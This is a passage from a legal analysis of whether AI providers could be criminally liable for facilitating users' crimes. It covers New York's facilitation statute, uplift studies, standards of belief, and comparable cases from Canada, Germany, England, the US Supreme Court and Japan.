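
His lawyer offered no real argument on appeal, so the decision is weak authority. But it suggests that taking a direct part in the crime can count as substantial help even when the offender hardly needed it.

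Guam's law uses the same phrase. The comment printed with the Guam Code Annotated's *Criminal Facilitation Established and Punished* explains its purpose with the example of a merchant who supplies yeast and sugar to someone known to be distilling illegal liquor. Jurors may ask whether the distiller could easily have obtained them elsewhere and, if so, could reasonably conclude that the merchant's help was not substantial.

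North Dakota wrote this idea into its statute, copying a 1971 draft federal criminal code that Congress never enacted. The facilitation section in the North Dakota Century Code's *Criminal Attempt* chapter applies only if the person helped uses the help to commit the intended felony or a similar one. One factor in judging whether the help was substantial is its "ready lawful availability from others". The federal drafters noted that lawmakers could instead make availability a complete defence, but North Dakota did not.

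That phrase would help an AI company, because a rival's chatbot is lawful and available in seconds. If five companies' models would all write the same fraudulent email, each company could point to the other four, and a jury could find that none of them gave substantial help. The factor made more sense for sugar, which is the same in every shop and can't be made safer by any of them. Applied to AI, it would reward a company for being no more careful than its competitors.

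### From a single answer to a whole model

Suppose a user planning to burgle a warehouse asks a chatbot how a common type of alarm works, and the model explains. If the burglar uses the explanation to get in, a New York prosecutor could call it a means and argue that it aided the burglary. But Breitel would probably have called this help casual, and if the burglar came in through a window without an alarm, the explanation did not aid the burglary. In Tennessee, one of the many facts a burglar needs would seldom be substantial assistance. In North Dakota, the provider could produce the manufacturer's manual to show that the information was readily available elsewhere.

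A tailored plan is easier to call substantial help than a manual or a map. Suppose a user uploads photographs and a floor plan of a warehouse, and the model works out a route, a list of tools and the best hour to arrive. The manual and the map may be public, but nobody has published a plan for robbing that warehouse. The link to the crime is also easier to prove, because the burglar's movements can be compared with the plan. The provider's best reply in North Dakota would be that another company's model would have written much the same plan.

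Working code is more like the gun in the commentary. A hacker who asks a model for a program and runs it has plainly received a means. Investigators can compare the program on the victim's computer with the one in the conversation, and a match would be strong evidence that the offender used the model's program and that it aided the crime. Whether the offender could have found the program elsewhere would depend on what it was. Free versions of many standard hacking tools are easy to find, but a program the model wrote for the victim's unusual software may not be available anywhere else.

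An agent that logs in to a stolen account and transfers the money for a user carries out part of the crime itself, which is more than Jones did when he passed the cocaine through the window. Even under the stricter statutes, the provider would struggle to argue that this did not aid the user, and it would do better to dispute the prosecution's claim about what it believed about the user.

Publishing a model's weights gives users more capability than other ways of providing a model, and leaves less evidence of what they do with it. Anyone who downloads the weights receives a means of doing many things, lawful and criminal. *Gordon* raises a problem of timing, because most of the people who will later misuse the model may have no plan to do so on the day of publication. A prosecutor would have to argue that the developer gives help at each download, and that the downloader already had the crime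 in mind. The prosecutor would then have to prove what the offender did with a model running on the offender's own computer. In North Dakota, the developer could also point out that other sites offer copies of its weights. The words "from others" literally cover this argument, though it seems a weak one for the company that released the weights.

### What uplift trials have found

The requirement that help in fact aid a felony roughly corresponds to what AI researchers call uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with other available means. Researchers measure uplift by giving only some participants access to AI and comparing how the two groups do on safe tasks that resemble the dangerous one.

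*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial of this kind in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the software that normally blocks dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

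The details were slightly more favourable to AI. Of the participants with access to it, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, against 55 percent of the others, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Those with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and got further through the procedures, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

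The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of difficult problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked either only with AI or only without it. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four problem sets the experts had attempted. Participants knew which condition they were in, which may have biased the comparison, and answering test problems correctly falls far short of producing a pathogen.

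The early evidence on hacking was closer to the laboratory result. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a trial from RAND, a research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with AI and half without, attempted three chains of hacking challenges. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains. On the easiest chain, completion with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant.

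Findings like these go out of date quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models that were public in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. This was not a controlled trial, but one was hardly necessary, because if a user who could not finish a challenge in eight hours with a chatbot can now have an agent finish it, the agent has aided that user.

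In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that its September models could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Anthropic added safeguards to the public version to prevent this.

### Why an average cannot convict

A jury has to decide whether a model aided one offender, but a laboratory trial measures the average effect on a group. If access to AI raises the chance of success by a factor of 1.42, the more exact figure from the laboratory trial, then 142 people succeed with it for every 100 who would succeed without it. The chance that AI made the difference for any one of those 142 is 42 in 142, or about 30 percent, because the other 100 would have succeeded anyway.

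The factor would have to exceed 2 for AI to be more likely than not to have made the difference. A factor of 4, roughly what Zhang and colleagues found for test answers, would raise the chance to 75 percent, which still leaves plenty of room for reasonable doubt. The offender may also differ from the average trial participant. A trained chemist gains less from a basic explanation than a novice does, and someone patient enough to plan a mass killing for a year may not resemble a student who signed up for a summer trial.

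A provider also cannot safely rely on a trial that found no uplift. The arithmetic holds only if AI never makes anyone do worse. If AI helps some people and misleads others, the average effect can be zero even though the people it helped could not have succeeded without it. Perhaps none of the four people who completed the core tasks with AI could have done so alone, while bad advice made as many others fail at tasks they could have completed without it.

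Some evidence suggests that bad advice did matter. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from that trial for one task, assembling pieces of DNA. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI access as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked. A lack of practical skill had looked like the main obstacle because only 12 of the 56 finished the task. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

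A prosecutor would need this kind of evidence, which traces one person's question, the model's answer, and what the person did with it. The same evidence could also clear a provider. If a model readily answered a would-be poisoner but recommended a harmless chemical, it did not aid a poisoning.

Even for one person, uplift is a stricter test than New York's. Uplift trials mostly measure how many people succeed, but someone can aid a crime that would have succeeded anyway, for example by holding the ladder for an agile burglar. The judges in *Llanos* asked whether the warning gained the occupants any extra time at all, which suggests that making a crime quicker or easier could be enough. On that view, the six days that AI saved people growing cells would count as aid even for those who would have succeeded without it.

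### When the information was already public

A provider whose model answered a criminal's question will very likely argue that the answer was already on the internet. This can mean that the information was too ordinary to be any real help, or that the offender would have found it elsewhere and committed the same crime. The argument could matter, for example, in the case of the Florida State University gunman, who chatted with ChatGPT.

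In New York, *Llanos* gives some support to the argument that the user could have found the same help elsewhere. If the test is what would have happened had the defendant done nothing, a user whose request was refused would still have had a search engine and several rival chatbots, and perhaps would have reached the same result. But the defendant in *Llanos* won because her warning had no effect, so the judges had no reason to consider whether someone else might have given it.

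The commentary's examples weigh against a provider that argues the offender could have found help elsewhere. A man who wants to shoot his wife can often buy a gun at another shop, and Denzer and McQuillan still thought the dealer guilty. The officer in Watson could presumably have found another guide to another dealer. New York's statute requires that the conduct aided the felony that took place, and does not mention where else the offender might have gone. Judges there would probably be more receptive to a provider's argument that its answer was useless to the offender than to an argument that someone else would have given it. In Guam and North Dakota, jurors can consider whether the offender could have found help elsewhere.

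The trials partly test the claim that public information is just as good as help from a model. In both biology studies, people without AI could search the whole public internet. They did about as well as people with AI at finishing the core laboratory tasks, which supports the claim, but far worse on the written problems. Finding the right page, understanding it and applying it to the problem can be most of the work. Zhang and colleagues also scored models from three companies separately when the models worked alone, but in both studies the people with AI could choose among several companies' models. A provider arguing that a rival's model would have helped just as much would need to know how people do with each company's model.

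The defence would also need evidence about the particular offender. A search history showing that he had the same instructions open an hour before the chat would help the defence more than proof that every public library had them.

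## How strong the provider's belief must be

In New York, a provider whose model helps a user commit a felony is guilty of facilitation only if it gave the help "believing it probable" that it was aiding someone who intended a crime. This standard requires more than suspicion but less than knowledge, and neither the legislature nor the courts have defined it more precisely.

### A policeman's revolver

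In June 1972, a New York City policeman named Harrison let a civilian have a loaded revolver, which the civilian used to commit a felony. A grand jury indicted Harrison for facilitation. In *People v. Harrison* (1972), Justice Arnold Fein of the New York Supreme Court accepted that the evidence showed both the handover and the felony, but he dismissed the indictment because no evidence showed that Harrison expected the civilian to use the gun for a crime. Fein reasoned that legislators could have let jurors presume such a belief from the transfer of a weapon, but had not done so.

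An AI provider would rely heavily on this. If a prosecutor proved only that a model wrote a malicious program and that a user then attacked a hospital with it, the case would have the same gap as Harrison's. A loaded revolver also suggests a crime more clearly than most of what a chatbot writes.

Fein drew on a law review article by Surrogate Sobel, a New York judge. According to Sobel, the first draft of the section covered a helper only if "he knows that another person is committing or intends to commit a crime". Kentucky's statute still requires knowledge. The final New York version replaced "knows" with "believing it probable". Sobel predicted that "as a practical matter only proof of knowledge will suffice at the trial", while grand juries would indict "indiscriminately" on the mere fact that somebody had helped. Fein thought that Harrison's indictment had this fault.

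The opinion is less helpful on how strong the belief must be. Fein used "belief", "any reason to believe" and "knowledge" interchangeably, and finally found no evidence of knowledge. But the prosecution had no evidence at all of what Harrison thought, so he would have won under any of the three standards.

Two later decisions treat belief as less than knowledge. In the New York Appellate Division's *People v. Lewis* (1979), the defendant told two undercover agents that he did not sell heroin but could get them some. He took their $180, kept $20 and paid a dealer with the rest. The court contrasted selling drugs, which requires knowledge, with facilitation, for which it "need only be shown" that the defendant believed he was probably aiding someone who intended to commit a crime.

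The New York Appellate Division's *People v. Howard* (1980) also depended on the difference between knowing about a crime and believing it probable. Howard told the police that he had found a pistol among his dead father's belongings and had given it to a man named Jett, who asked for it. Jett had no licence, but the prosecution never proved that Howard knew this, and the judges thought a jury might conclude that he "merely believed it probable" that Jett's possession would be illegal. They ordered a new trial because the jury should have been allowed to consider facilitation.

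*Howard* doesn't fit AI providers well as a precedent, because Howard was uncertain about a licence, whereas a provider would usually be uncertain about what a user planned to do. Fein had also required an intention to commit some crime beyond possessing the weapon, and the judges in *Howard* did not. Both appellate decisions still contradict Sobel if he meant that the law requires knowledge, but not his practical prediction, since neither upheld a conviction of someone who merely thought a crime probable. Lipton, Letizia and Watson all had a fairly clear idea of what they were helping with.

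### No official definition of "probable"

The New York Penal Law's *§ 15.00 Culpability; definitions of terms* lists the four usual mental elements, from intent down to negligence, but not "believing it probable". The contents page of New York's model jury instructions on facilitation lists only a charge for each version of the offence, with no separate definition of "probable". A judge would probably leave jurors to give the word its everyday meaning.

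The New York statute is clearer about what the provider must believe, which is that the other person currently intends to commit a crime. Section 45 of the English Act requires a belief that an offence will be committed. Suppose a provider thinks that a user is serious about poisoning a reservoir but is almost certain to fail or give up. In New York the provider has the necessary belief, although it is guilty only if its help actually aids a felony. In England it probably lacks the necessary belief, unless it expects the user at least to attempt a crime that its help would assist.

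### From knowledge to recklessness

Imagine that an employee of an AI company reviews a conversation in which a user has asked for a program that will lock all the files on a small firm's computers. The employee lets the user continue. What a prosecutor would have to prove about the employee depends on the standard. (Whether the employee's belief counts as the company's is a separate matter.)

| Standard | What the prosecutor must prove | Does the employee's actual state of mind matter? |
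|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The employee was aware that the user intended to attack the firm | Yes |
| Wilful blindness | The employee thought this highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out | Yes |
| Belief that a crime will occur | The employee believed that the user would attack the firm | Yes |
| Belief that a crime is probable | The employee believed that the user probably intended to attack the firm | Yes |
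| Reasonable cause to believe | A reasonable person who had the same information would have believed it | No |
| Recklessness | The employee realised that there was a substantial and unjustifiable risk of an attack and ignored it | Yes |

The order is only rough. Reasonable cause to believe differs in kind from the other standards, because an employee can be convicted under it after honestly missing a threat that most people would have seen, perhaps by skimming the conversation or taking the user for a security consultant. That employee would not be guilty under New York's facilitation statute, which requires an actual belief. Arizona's court took the same approach to the boy whose guests damaged his grandmother's house.

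What a reasonable person would have thought still matters as evidence. William Donnino's commentary on the New York Penal Law explains that jurors deciding whether somebody acted knowingly may consider what the person did and said and the surrounding circumstances. They would presumably judge belief the same way. If the user had named the firm and discussed how much ransom to demand, few jurors would accept that the employee suspected nothing.

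Recklessness also requires an actual state of mind. Donnino quotes a 2011 decision under which jurors must consider the risk the defendant "actually perceived", not the one she should have perceived. Recklessness comes last in the table because the risk can be well below even odds. But it is stricter than facilitation in requiring that the risk be unjustifiable and that ignoring it be a "gross deviation" from how a reasonable person would behave.

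For AI, this second requirement could matter more than the percentage. Suppose one in ten people who ask for a certain kind of program want it for a crime. If the likely crime is a minor fraud, a jury could decide that the program's value to the other nine justifies the risk, but if it is a mass killing, a far smaller risk might be unjustifiable. New York's facilitation offence does not allow this weighing. A provider that thinks a massacre is possible but unlikely does not meet the belief requirement, while one that thinks a minor felony is probable does, however useful its service is to everybody else.

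### Helpers who avoid finding out

The leading American case on wilful blindness is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had an American patent on a fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one of the fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything but its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. Eight of the nine justices held that a jury could treat this as knowledge of the patent.

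Justice Alito set two requirements, which he drew from criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Deliberate indifference to a known risk is not enough. This was a civil patent case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the test could extend to all federal crimes that require knowledge.

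In New York a prosecutor would hardly need this doctrine for facilitation, because anyone who thinks a crime highly probable already believes it probable. Wilful blindness would be more useful under a statute that requires knowledge, like Kentucky's, if the state's courts accepted it. An AI company that told its staff to stop reading a particular user's conversations because they were becoming alarming would fit Alito's test well. A company that kept few records about anybody would fit it less easily, because it might never have thought a crime by any particular user highly probable.

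### Files with instructions for crime

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Hamilton* (2005) is closer to the business of supplying information. René Hamilton emailed more than 300 people an advertisement for "Top Secret" computer files, priced at US$50. The advertisement promised software that would generate valid credit card numbers and said shops did not stock such programs "for obvious reasons". He made at least 20 sales. The files ran to about 2,000 pages and also included bomb recipes and a guide to burglary, which Hamilton said he had not read.

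Prosecutors charged him with counselling four crimes that nobody had committed. Counselling means encouraging a crime, and it is an offence even if the crime never happens. The trial judge acquitted him of all four charges, partly because his "motivation was monetary". The Supreme Court of Canada voted six to three to order a new trial for counselling fraud, because wanting money is a motive and does not rule out intending that buyers use the numbers. The court upheld the acquittals concerning bombs and burglary because the trial judge had found that the defendant did not mean to induce anybody to commit those crimes.

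Justice Fish, for the majority, held that a person who counsels a crime need not intend it to happen, as long as they are aware of an unjustified risk that the crime is "in fact likely to be committed" as a result. This is a form of recklessness, but "likely" puts it close to New York's "probable". A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that the court had set the threshold fairly high because no crime follows. The three dissenting judges would have required an intention to persuade somebody to commit the crime, partly to protect freedom of expression.

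Under *Hamilton*, the offence requires active encouragement, so merely supplying dangerous information, such as instructions for a crime, is not enough. A chatbot that explains how card fraud works would therefore be a weaker case for liability than Hamilton's advertisement, which urged readers to imagine what they could do with the numbers. Fish also declined to extend the offence to deal with the dangers of the internet, leaving that to Parliament.

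### The German rule for everyday business

German courts have a special rule for "neutral" help, meaning help given to an offender in the ordinary course of the helper's work. *4 StR 482/24* (2025), a decision of the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), sets out the rule. If the offender is interested only in committing a crime and the helper knows it, even routine professional help is criminal. If the helper thinks misuse merely possible, the help is normally not criminal, unless the risk the helper recognised was so high that helping amounted to making common cause with somebody visibly inclined to commit the crime.

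The defendant ran a building firm and hired subcontractors whose real boss cheated the social security system by under-reporting wages. The subcontractors moved their workers to a new company whenever the old one had served its purpose. The defendant knew about the cheating, but the BGH held that hiring the subcontractors, renting them housing for their workers and introducing their boss to a tax adviser were all neutral, because a genuine building business needs such things whether or not it cheats. The defendant was guilty because he had also helped to move contracts from one company to the next and had kept misleading records. The court upheld the guilty verdicts on three of the four counts but sent the sentences back to the lower court.

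Knowledge alone was therefore not enough to convict him for his ordinary business dealings. By the same reasoning, an AI model's help is neutral when it drafts real invoices for a tax cheat, but not when it fabricates invoices for him and a person at the company knows this. If the provider only suspected the customer, a belief that a crime was slightly more likely than not might satisfy New York's statute but fall short of the very high risk that German law requires.

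The German rule is more generous to businesses than to other helpers. Under the BGH's *5 StR 542/23* (2024), an ordinary helper need only think the essential features of the crime possible and accept them. A friend who lends a burglar a crowbar could thus be convicted on a suspicion that would not be enough to convict a shop that sold the burglar one. New York's law makes no such distinction, and its drafters used a gun seller and a telephone company as examples of facilitators.

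### Whether "probable" means more than half

The better reading of "probable" in the facilitation statute is more than 50 per cent likely, although none of the New York decisions discussed here adopts a figure. This is the word's everyday meaning, and it fits the statute's history, since the drafters moved down from "knows" to "probable" and could have gone on to "possible". A prosecutor might point out that American police can arrest somebody on "probable cause" without thinking guilt more likely than innocence, but the facilitation statute describes what a person believed, not the grounds for an arrest.

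It would help if a court or legislature settled how strong the provider's belief must be. In *Hamilton*, Justice Fish cited a scholar's complaint that Canadian judges had defined the risk needed for recklessness as uncertainty, probability, likelihood or possibility, sometimes using two of these in one case.

The helper must also believe two things together: that the other person intends a crime, and that the help is aiding that person. Levine (1969), a district attorney in upstate New York, gives a similar reading in *The New York Penal Law*, describing facilitation as conduct that the helper believes "will probably aid" a crime. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a user intends a burglary, and a 60 per cent chance that the model's vague answer would help a burglar. If the two are independent, the chance that the company is aiding a would-be burglar is 42 per cent.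 On this view, the employee does not believe that the company is probably aiding a burglar, even though he believes that the user probably intends a burglary. A jury could reach the same conclusion without using figures, as few people reason in them.

### A probable crime, proved beyond reasonable doubt

None of this lowers the standard of proof. Under the model instruction in Law of Self Defense's *New York Criminal Jury Instructions & Model Colloquies*, jurors must presume the defendant innocent, and the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt. The New York State Unified Court System notes that a lower standard applies to proving the county where a crime took place, but not to proving the defendant's state of mind. Jurors must therefore be convinced beyond a reasonable doubt that the helper thought the crime was probable.

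Suppose the employee who read the conversation wrote in a note, "I'd say 60 per cent he's going to attack them." If nobody disputes that the note is genuine and sincere, jurors can be certain that the employee believed an attack probable. The employee's doubt about what the user would do is not a reason to acquit. Now suppose there is no note, and the jurors think there is an 80 per cent chance that the employee knew exactly what the user was planning. They must acquit, even though knowledge is more than the statute requires.

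Jurors also should not multiply the two figures. If they are 95 per cent sure that the employee put the chance of a crime at 60 per cent, the product, 57 per cent, is neither how sure they are nor how likely the employee thought the crime was.

Sobel may have expected only proof of knowledge to succeed because jurors cannot see a hesitant belief. The strongest evidence of what a helper thought is usually that the offender told the helper the plan, in which case the helper knew. Occasionally a helper testifies to a belief that falls short of knowledge. In a New York decision published by FindLaw, a woman's own testimony established that she had believed she was probably aiding people who intended to commit a crime. An AI company's records of how suspicious its staff are of particular users might provide such evidence without a confession.

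## Believing that some users will offend, or that this user will

The employee in these examples was thinking about one user. A company's beliefs about crime on its service are usually vaguer. Its managers may be sure that some customers are planning fraud, or worse, without suspecting anyone in particular. New York's statute refers to "a person who intends to commit a crime", and whether "some customer or other" counts as such a person is probably the largest obstacle to convicting an AI provider of facilitation.

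### One in a million, 100 million times

Suppose a provider has 100 million users, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of planning a serious crime. The provider should expect about 100 of them to be planning one. If the users make their plans independently, the chance that none of them is planning a serious crime is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The provider can therefore be almost certain that at least one user is planning a serious crime, but the chance that a randomly chosen user is doing so is still one in a million.

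This company believes that some unidentified users among many intend to commit crimes (a population-level belief), but it does not believe that any particular user probably does (an individual belief).

The facilitator must also believe that the help is probably aiding the offender, but this makes little difference to the calculation. If only one in ten of the would-be offenders gets useful help from the model, the provider should still expect to aid ten of them, and it has a more than 99.99 per cent chance of aiding at least one.

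If believing that some users will offend were enough for guilt, a provider's guilt would depend largely on how many users it had. If each user had a one-in-a-million chance of offending, the chance of having at least one offender would pass 50 per cent at about 693,000 users. A company would acquire the guilty belief at about its 693,000th registration, although it knew no more about that customer than about the others and treated them all as before. A competitor with the same product and safeguards but half a million users would not have the belief.

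### Who "a person" is

The statute can be read either way. Someone who believes he is helping "a person who intends to commit a crime" may have a particular person in mind, or may believe only that at least one of the people he helps has that intent. A prosecutor would argue for the second, looser reading and point out that the statute does not require the helper to know the offender's name.

A prosecutor could rightly argue that someone can believe a particular person will commit a crime without knowing that person's name. Suppose a man hides a loaded pistol in the back room of a bar, having heard that one of the three regulars will collect it that night to shoot a rival. He does not know which regular it will be, but he believes that whoever collects the gun intends murder. An AI company could likewise believe that the owner of an anonymous account is planning a robbery.

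The case is harder if a dealer sells a pistol to each of the three regulars, knowing that exactly one of them is planning a murder. Each customer has only a one-in-three chance of being that person, so at each sale the dealer does not believe it probable that he is arming the murderer. But he knows that the three sales together will. He has the guilty belief if his "conduct" is all three sales, but not if it is each sale taken separately, and the statute does not settle which it is.

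A prosecutor would find it easier to argue that a developer has the necessary belief about its users as a group if it publishes a model's weights than if it runs a chat service. Publishing weights is a single act that serves everyone who later downloads them, while each chat reply is naturally seen as a separate act serving one user. The rule in *People v. Gordon* that the offender must already intend the crime would still be an obstacle.

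The rest of the section favours the narrower reading. The helper must believe that he is aiding a person who intends a crime, must provide "such person" with the means or opportunity, and must in fact aid "such person" to commit it. The person the helper has in mind, the person who receives the help and the person who commits the felony are all supposed to be the same. If a belief about no particular person were enough, a prosecutor could wait until one of a company's 100 million users committed a felony and then claim that the company's belief had been about that user.

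The New York Supreme Court's *People v. Jennings* (1979) gives this reading some support. In February 1978, Alfred Jennings met an undercover police officer who wanted two ounces of heroin, took him to a bar in Manhattan and introduced the officer to his sister. Jennings waited while they negotiated, then gave the officer a phone number to call whenever he needed anything. The next day, the sister sold the officer the heroin for $3,000.

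Jennings argued that his case was like *Gordon*, but Justice Robert Haft disagreed. The dealer in *Gordon* could not have "intended" to sell to a trooper he had never heard of. Jennings, however, had brought a willing buyer to a seller, and Haft thought it clear that the sister then intended the sale.

The dealer in *Gordon* was presumably ready to sell to whoever came to the door. On Haft's account, that general readiness was not an intention to make the sale that took place. The same approach would exclude many users an AI provider might worry about, such as people who would commit a fraud given an easy chance but have no fraud in mind. If the offender's state of mind must be that specific, it would be odd to let the helper's belief about the offender be entirely general.

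Haft's reasoning is open to criticism, because a shopkeeper opening his shop surely intends to sell to customers he has never met. Haft also decided only whether the evidence supported an indictment. Even if another court held that being ready to sell to anyone counted as intent, a prosecutor would still need to show that the helper had this dealer in mind rather than the drug trade in general.

### Statistical knowledge

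In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the American law professor Kenneth Simons distinguished individualised knowledge (awareness that one's conduct will harm a particular victim) from statistical knowledge (awareness that an activity or a long series of acts will harm somebody). The law usually treats acting with individualised knowledge as much more culpable, even if the statistical knowledge is just as certain. Simons found this surprisingly difficult to justify but gave it a qualified defence, arguing that acting with statistical knowledge is ordinarily less culpable and often not culpable at all.

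The directors of a firm that digs a long tunnel may be practically certain, from the record of earlier tunnels, that at least one worker will die. If they take proper precautions, hardly anyone would call them killers. But a foreman who sets off an explosive charge knowing that a man is standing beside it is a killer, even though the directors were just as sure that someone would die.

One reason is that the foreman could have prevented the death by waiting until the man moved, whereas the directors could have ruled out any deaths only by not building the tunnel. An AI company is in the foreman's position if it has identified a user who seems to be planning a poisoning. To be sure of never helping a poisoner, it would have to withdraw the model from everyone or make it nearly useless.

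Another reason is that acceptable risks do not become unacceptable when they are added together. A careful driver runs a tiny risk of killing someone on each trip. A delivery company with 50,000 careful drivers can be nearly certain of a death within a few years, but that does not make any of the trips wrong.

Perhaps the best reason to read New York's facilitation statute as requiring a belief about the individual user is that a provider with excellent safeguards and one with none can both be sure that some users will get through. If that belief were enough, the offence would treat the two providers' states of mind as equally guilty. An obvious objection is that victims suffer the same harm whether or not the provider suspected a particular user. A company that expects 100 of its users to commit serious crimes, and could cheaply prevent half of those crimes, has a lot to answer for even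 if it suspects no one in particular. But its fault is that it took too few precautions, which the law of recklessness can take into account and New York's facilitation offence cannot.

Simons was concerned with how precisely someone foresees the victim, but facilitation depends on how precisely the helper has identified the offender. A provider that knows a user is planning to open fire on a crowd has an individual belief about the offender, even though it doesn't know who will be hit.

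### Suppliers to the public in the U.S. Supreme Court

The U.S. Supreme Court has ruled for companies that serve the general public in three recent civil cases. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued several social media companies under the Antiterrorism Act's civil provisions. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, the justices required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", so providing a generic service that bad actors later misuse is not enough.

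In *Smith & Wesson*, Mexico's 2025 case against the gun manufacturers, the Supreme Court applied the criminal test for accomplices. Mexico did not have to identify a specific illegal sale, but without one it had to plausibly allege that the manufacturers' help was pervasive, systemic and culpable. In theory, then, a supplier can be an accomplice to the crimes of a whole population if it helps enough and wants the crimes to happen.

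*Cox v. Sony*, the 2026 copyright case, is different because the company had information about particular accounts. Cox won even though it had received more than 160,000 infringement notices, each tied to a subscriber's internet address. An internet provider is not liable merely because it continues to serve known infringers, as Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* explains. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the standard: a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement".

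Justice Thomas wrote the opinion. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed only with the result. Sotomayor reasoned from the law of aiding and abetting and relied on *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*.

Cox's victory would do little to help an AI provider charged with facilitation, which requires no such intent. Notices about particular accounts would help a prosecutor prove that the provider believed a particular user would offend. But the notices Cox received identified internet connections, which a family or a café's customers may share, so a company may still not know which person is the offender. Shared chatbot accounts raise the same difficulty.

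*Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* are more useful to providers. Neither decided what "believing it probable" means, because neither concerned a law with that wording. But the justices were clearly unwilling to treat serving the public as taking part in whatever some customers did with the service. A New York judge would have to be bolder than they were to find that a company thinking only of its customers in general had "a person" in mind.

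### Chemicals for drug dealers

English law is more open to liability based on the belief that some users will offend. The Court of Appeal's *S & H v R* (2011), better known as *R v Sadique*, concerned Omar Sadique and Zakir Hussain, who supplied benzocaine, lignocaine and other chemicals across the country. Prosecutors alleged that drug dealers used the chemicals to dilute their drugs and that the two men knew it. The men said their business was legitimate.

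The prosecutors charged all the supplies between January 2009 and June 2010 as one act of assistance, rather than charging each delivery separately. They used section 46, which applies when the helper believes that one or more of several offences will be committed but has no belief about which. The Act allows this because an "act" includes a course of conduct. It is unsettled in New York whether to look at one sale or a whole evening's trade, but this is less of a problem in England because of that provision.

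David Perry, for the prosecution, argued that it should be enough for the men to believe that one of the offences might be committed. The appeal judges refused to read "will" as "might", but they added that the helper does not need to know who will commit the offence or who the victim will be.

Under these rulings, section 46, read literally, could apply to any large AI provider, as well as to telephone networks and supermarkets that sell kitchen knives. The managers of an AI company with 100 million users are certain that some users will commit fraud and that the model will help some of them do it. The managers do not need to know which users will offend. They also do not know whether the crime will be bank fraud or blackmail, but section 46 exists for helpers who do not know which crime to expect. In a later appeal, reported in WLR Daily's *Regina v Sadique (Omar)* (2013), the court confirmed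 that a single charge under the section can cover one or more offences.

Parliament surely did not intend to make all these companies criminals, and the defence of acting reasonably under section 50 should usually protect a company with sensible safeguards. The contrast with New York makes some sense, because a law that lets jurors weigh the value of a lawful business has less need for a close link between the helper and the offender.

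The Court of Appeal's ruling on a piece of evidence was another sign that belief about an anonymous minority might not be enough. Police had traced eleven customers who, prosecutors said, were drug dealers, and the defence wanted to keep this from the jury. The judges allowed the evidence in principle. They reasoned that the two men were more likely to have known what the chemicals were for the more of their customers were dealers, and less likely to have known about "the odd bad apple" the more legitimate customers they had.

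That reasoning is sensible for a small firm, where a high share of dealers is hard to miss, but it does not suit an AI provider. A company with 100 million users, 100 of them dishonest, is very unlikely to know which ones they are, yet it can be certain that some users are dishonest, and its certainty grows as it adds users. The judges seem to have had in mind a supplier who learns the truth about its customers, not one who infers from statistics that a few must be criminals.

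Sadique and Hussain also complained that the section would punish lawful traders. The judges replied that there was "nothing new" in holding traders liable, and cited a 1959 decision and a recent case about items that had lawful uses but could also be used to grow cannabis. Selling a general-purpose product therefore does not automatically protect the seller from liability.

Other suppliers charged under section 46 have dealt more closely with drug dealers than any chatbot company does with its users. In *R v Rowlands*, a 2019 Court of Appeal sentencing decision, a man decided after talking to a cocaine dealer to make money as a middleman selling benzocaine to drug dealers. He knew what his customers did with it without having to infer it from statistics, and he pleaded guilty to two offences under the section.

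### Winny and the share of users who infringe

Japan's Supreme Court has dealt much more directly with a developer's belief that some users will offend. Isamu Kaneko developed Winny, a free program that let people exchange files directly and made the senders hard to identify. He released a trial version on his website in May 2002 and continued to improve the program. In September 2003, two users downloaded new versions and used them to share 25 video games and two films without permission. Prosecutors charged Kaneko as an accessory to their crimes, although he had only offered the program to the general public.

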